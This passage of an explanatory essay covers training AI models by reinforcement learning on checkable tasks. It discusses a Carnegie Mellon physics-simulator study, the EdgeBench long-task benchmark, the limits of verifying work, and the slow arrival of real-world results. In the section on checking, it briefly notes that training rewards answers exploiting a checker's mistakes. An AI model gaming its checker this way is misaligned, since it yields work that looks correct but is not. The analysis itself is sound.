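In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University produced questions without experts. Their program assembles random scenes from blocks, pulleys, slopes and other parts. A physics simulator works out what happens, and the program turns the result into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. A language model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

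A model might get the right answer to some questions through a shortcut, such as treating two sliding objects as one. To find these questions, the program removes parts of the scene or glues them together, then runs the simulation again. If the answer doesn't change, the program discards the question. This filter removed about 15% of the questions. With it, the smallest model improved from 5.7% to 13.2% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, compared with an improvement to only 7.1% without it.

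| Model | Olympiad mechanics before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The paper's summary gives gains of 5 to 10 percentage points, but these results show gains of about 4 to 7.5. The test has only 77 questions, so a five-point gain is about four more correct answers. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because five models improved consistently. The 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 34% to 52% on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam.

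The models in *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* read written questions and receive rewards for correct numbers, although Lindahl (2026) describes them as learning by observing how the simulated world behaves. The method supplies a lot of practice in a subject where questions with answers are scarce. But mechanics problems were already checkable, and no such simulator exists for negotiating a contract.

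### Learning during a long task

Another approach is to let an agent learn from feedback while it works. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July study from ByteDance's Seed research group, tested five leading models on 134 tasks drawn from real work, including software, science, mathematics and professional services. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and the agents had at least 12. The agents could run their own tests without limit and submit work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden cases or criteria.

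Average scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is time, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is four hours and β is 1. The score is then 30 after four hours, 45 after 12 and 54 after 36. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

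The study reports that models' learning speed has doubled roughly every three months, and that agents did better by continuing their work than by starting afresh. This is more encouraging than the board game experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cited, in which practice didn't help. But *EdgeBench* counts an agent's best score so far, which can never fall, and its tasks were chosen to allow step-by-step improvement. Much of the learning may be revision of one piece of work, which wouldn't necessarily help with the next job.

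The paper's tasks run in isolated computer workspaces, although its title includes the phrase "real world environments". Only 19 of the 134 tasks are professional knowledge work, and many of those use rubrics to imitate a client's review. The agents improved where someone had already set up useful feedback.

### Is checking always easier than producing?

Recognising good work is not always easier than producing it, though attempts to make work checkable usually assume that it is. The assumption holds for Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easier than solving the puzzle. But it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, while no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the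 checker would be wrong about that program.

In practice, a customer can demand a simpler program or a proof, and reject anything too hard to check. Proof assistants make this possible in mathematics. So the theoretical limit doesn't prevent people from getting checkable work, although they may have to turn down good work they can't verify.

Claims about all possible inputs are a more practical problem. One input can show that a program has a security flaw, but showing that it has none means ruling out a flaw on every input. A program that fails on one input in a million has about a 37% chance of passing a million random tests. Training makes this worse because it also rewards answers that exploit the checker's mistakes.

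AI critics can help by pointing out flaws to people. Developers can estimate how many flaws the critics miss by planting known ones and counting how many the critics find. But developers learn little from this about kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant. A business plan, for example, works only if no competitor, regulator or customer reacts in a way that ruins it, and there is no complete list of reactions to test.

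### What if the results take years?

Patel and Kourabi think rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to areas with no clear right answer, such as strategy. A rubric can check whether a business plan includes a budget and considers competitors, but a plan that does both may still lose money. Rubrics also share the limit that Silver and Sutton saw in human ratings, since a strategy better than the experts' own might lose marks.

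Training on actual results would avoid this, but it would be extremely slow. Suppose training takes 200 steps, as it did for most of the Carnegie Mellon models, and each step must wait for the results of the last. The waiting would total about 33 hours if results took ten minutes to arrive, and 50 years if they took three months. More computers would allow more attempts at each step, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for customers to decide.

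Many decisions also happen only once. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but a government can't try 64 pension reforms from the same starting point. Even over a long series of separate decisions, the results depend a lot on luck. By a standard calculation, it takes nearly 800 independent plans to reliably distinguish a strategist whose plans succeed 55% of the time from one whose plans succeed half the time. Few companies make that many major strategic decisions.

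Developers can get round some of this. An online shop can test two prices on thousands of customers in a day, and some governments can try a policy in randomly chosen towns before adopting it nationally. Historical cases provide results without the wait, though they don't show what would have happened after a different decision. Much of a strategist's work is also made up of smaller tasks that can be checked sooner. An AI could practise the accounting, legal research and drafting for a merger on thousands of examples, but it would have far fewer from which to learn whether the merger was a good idea.
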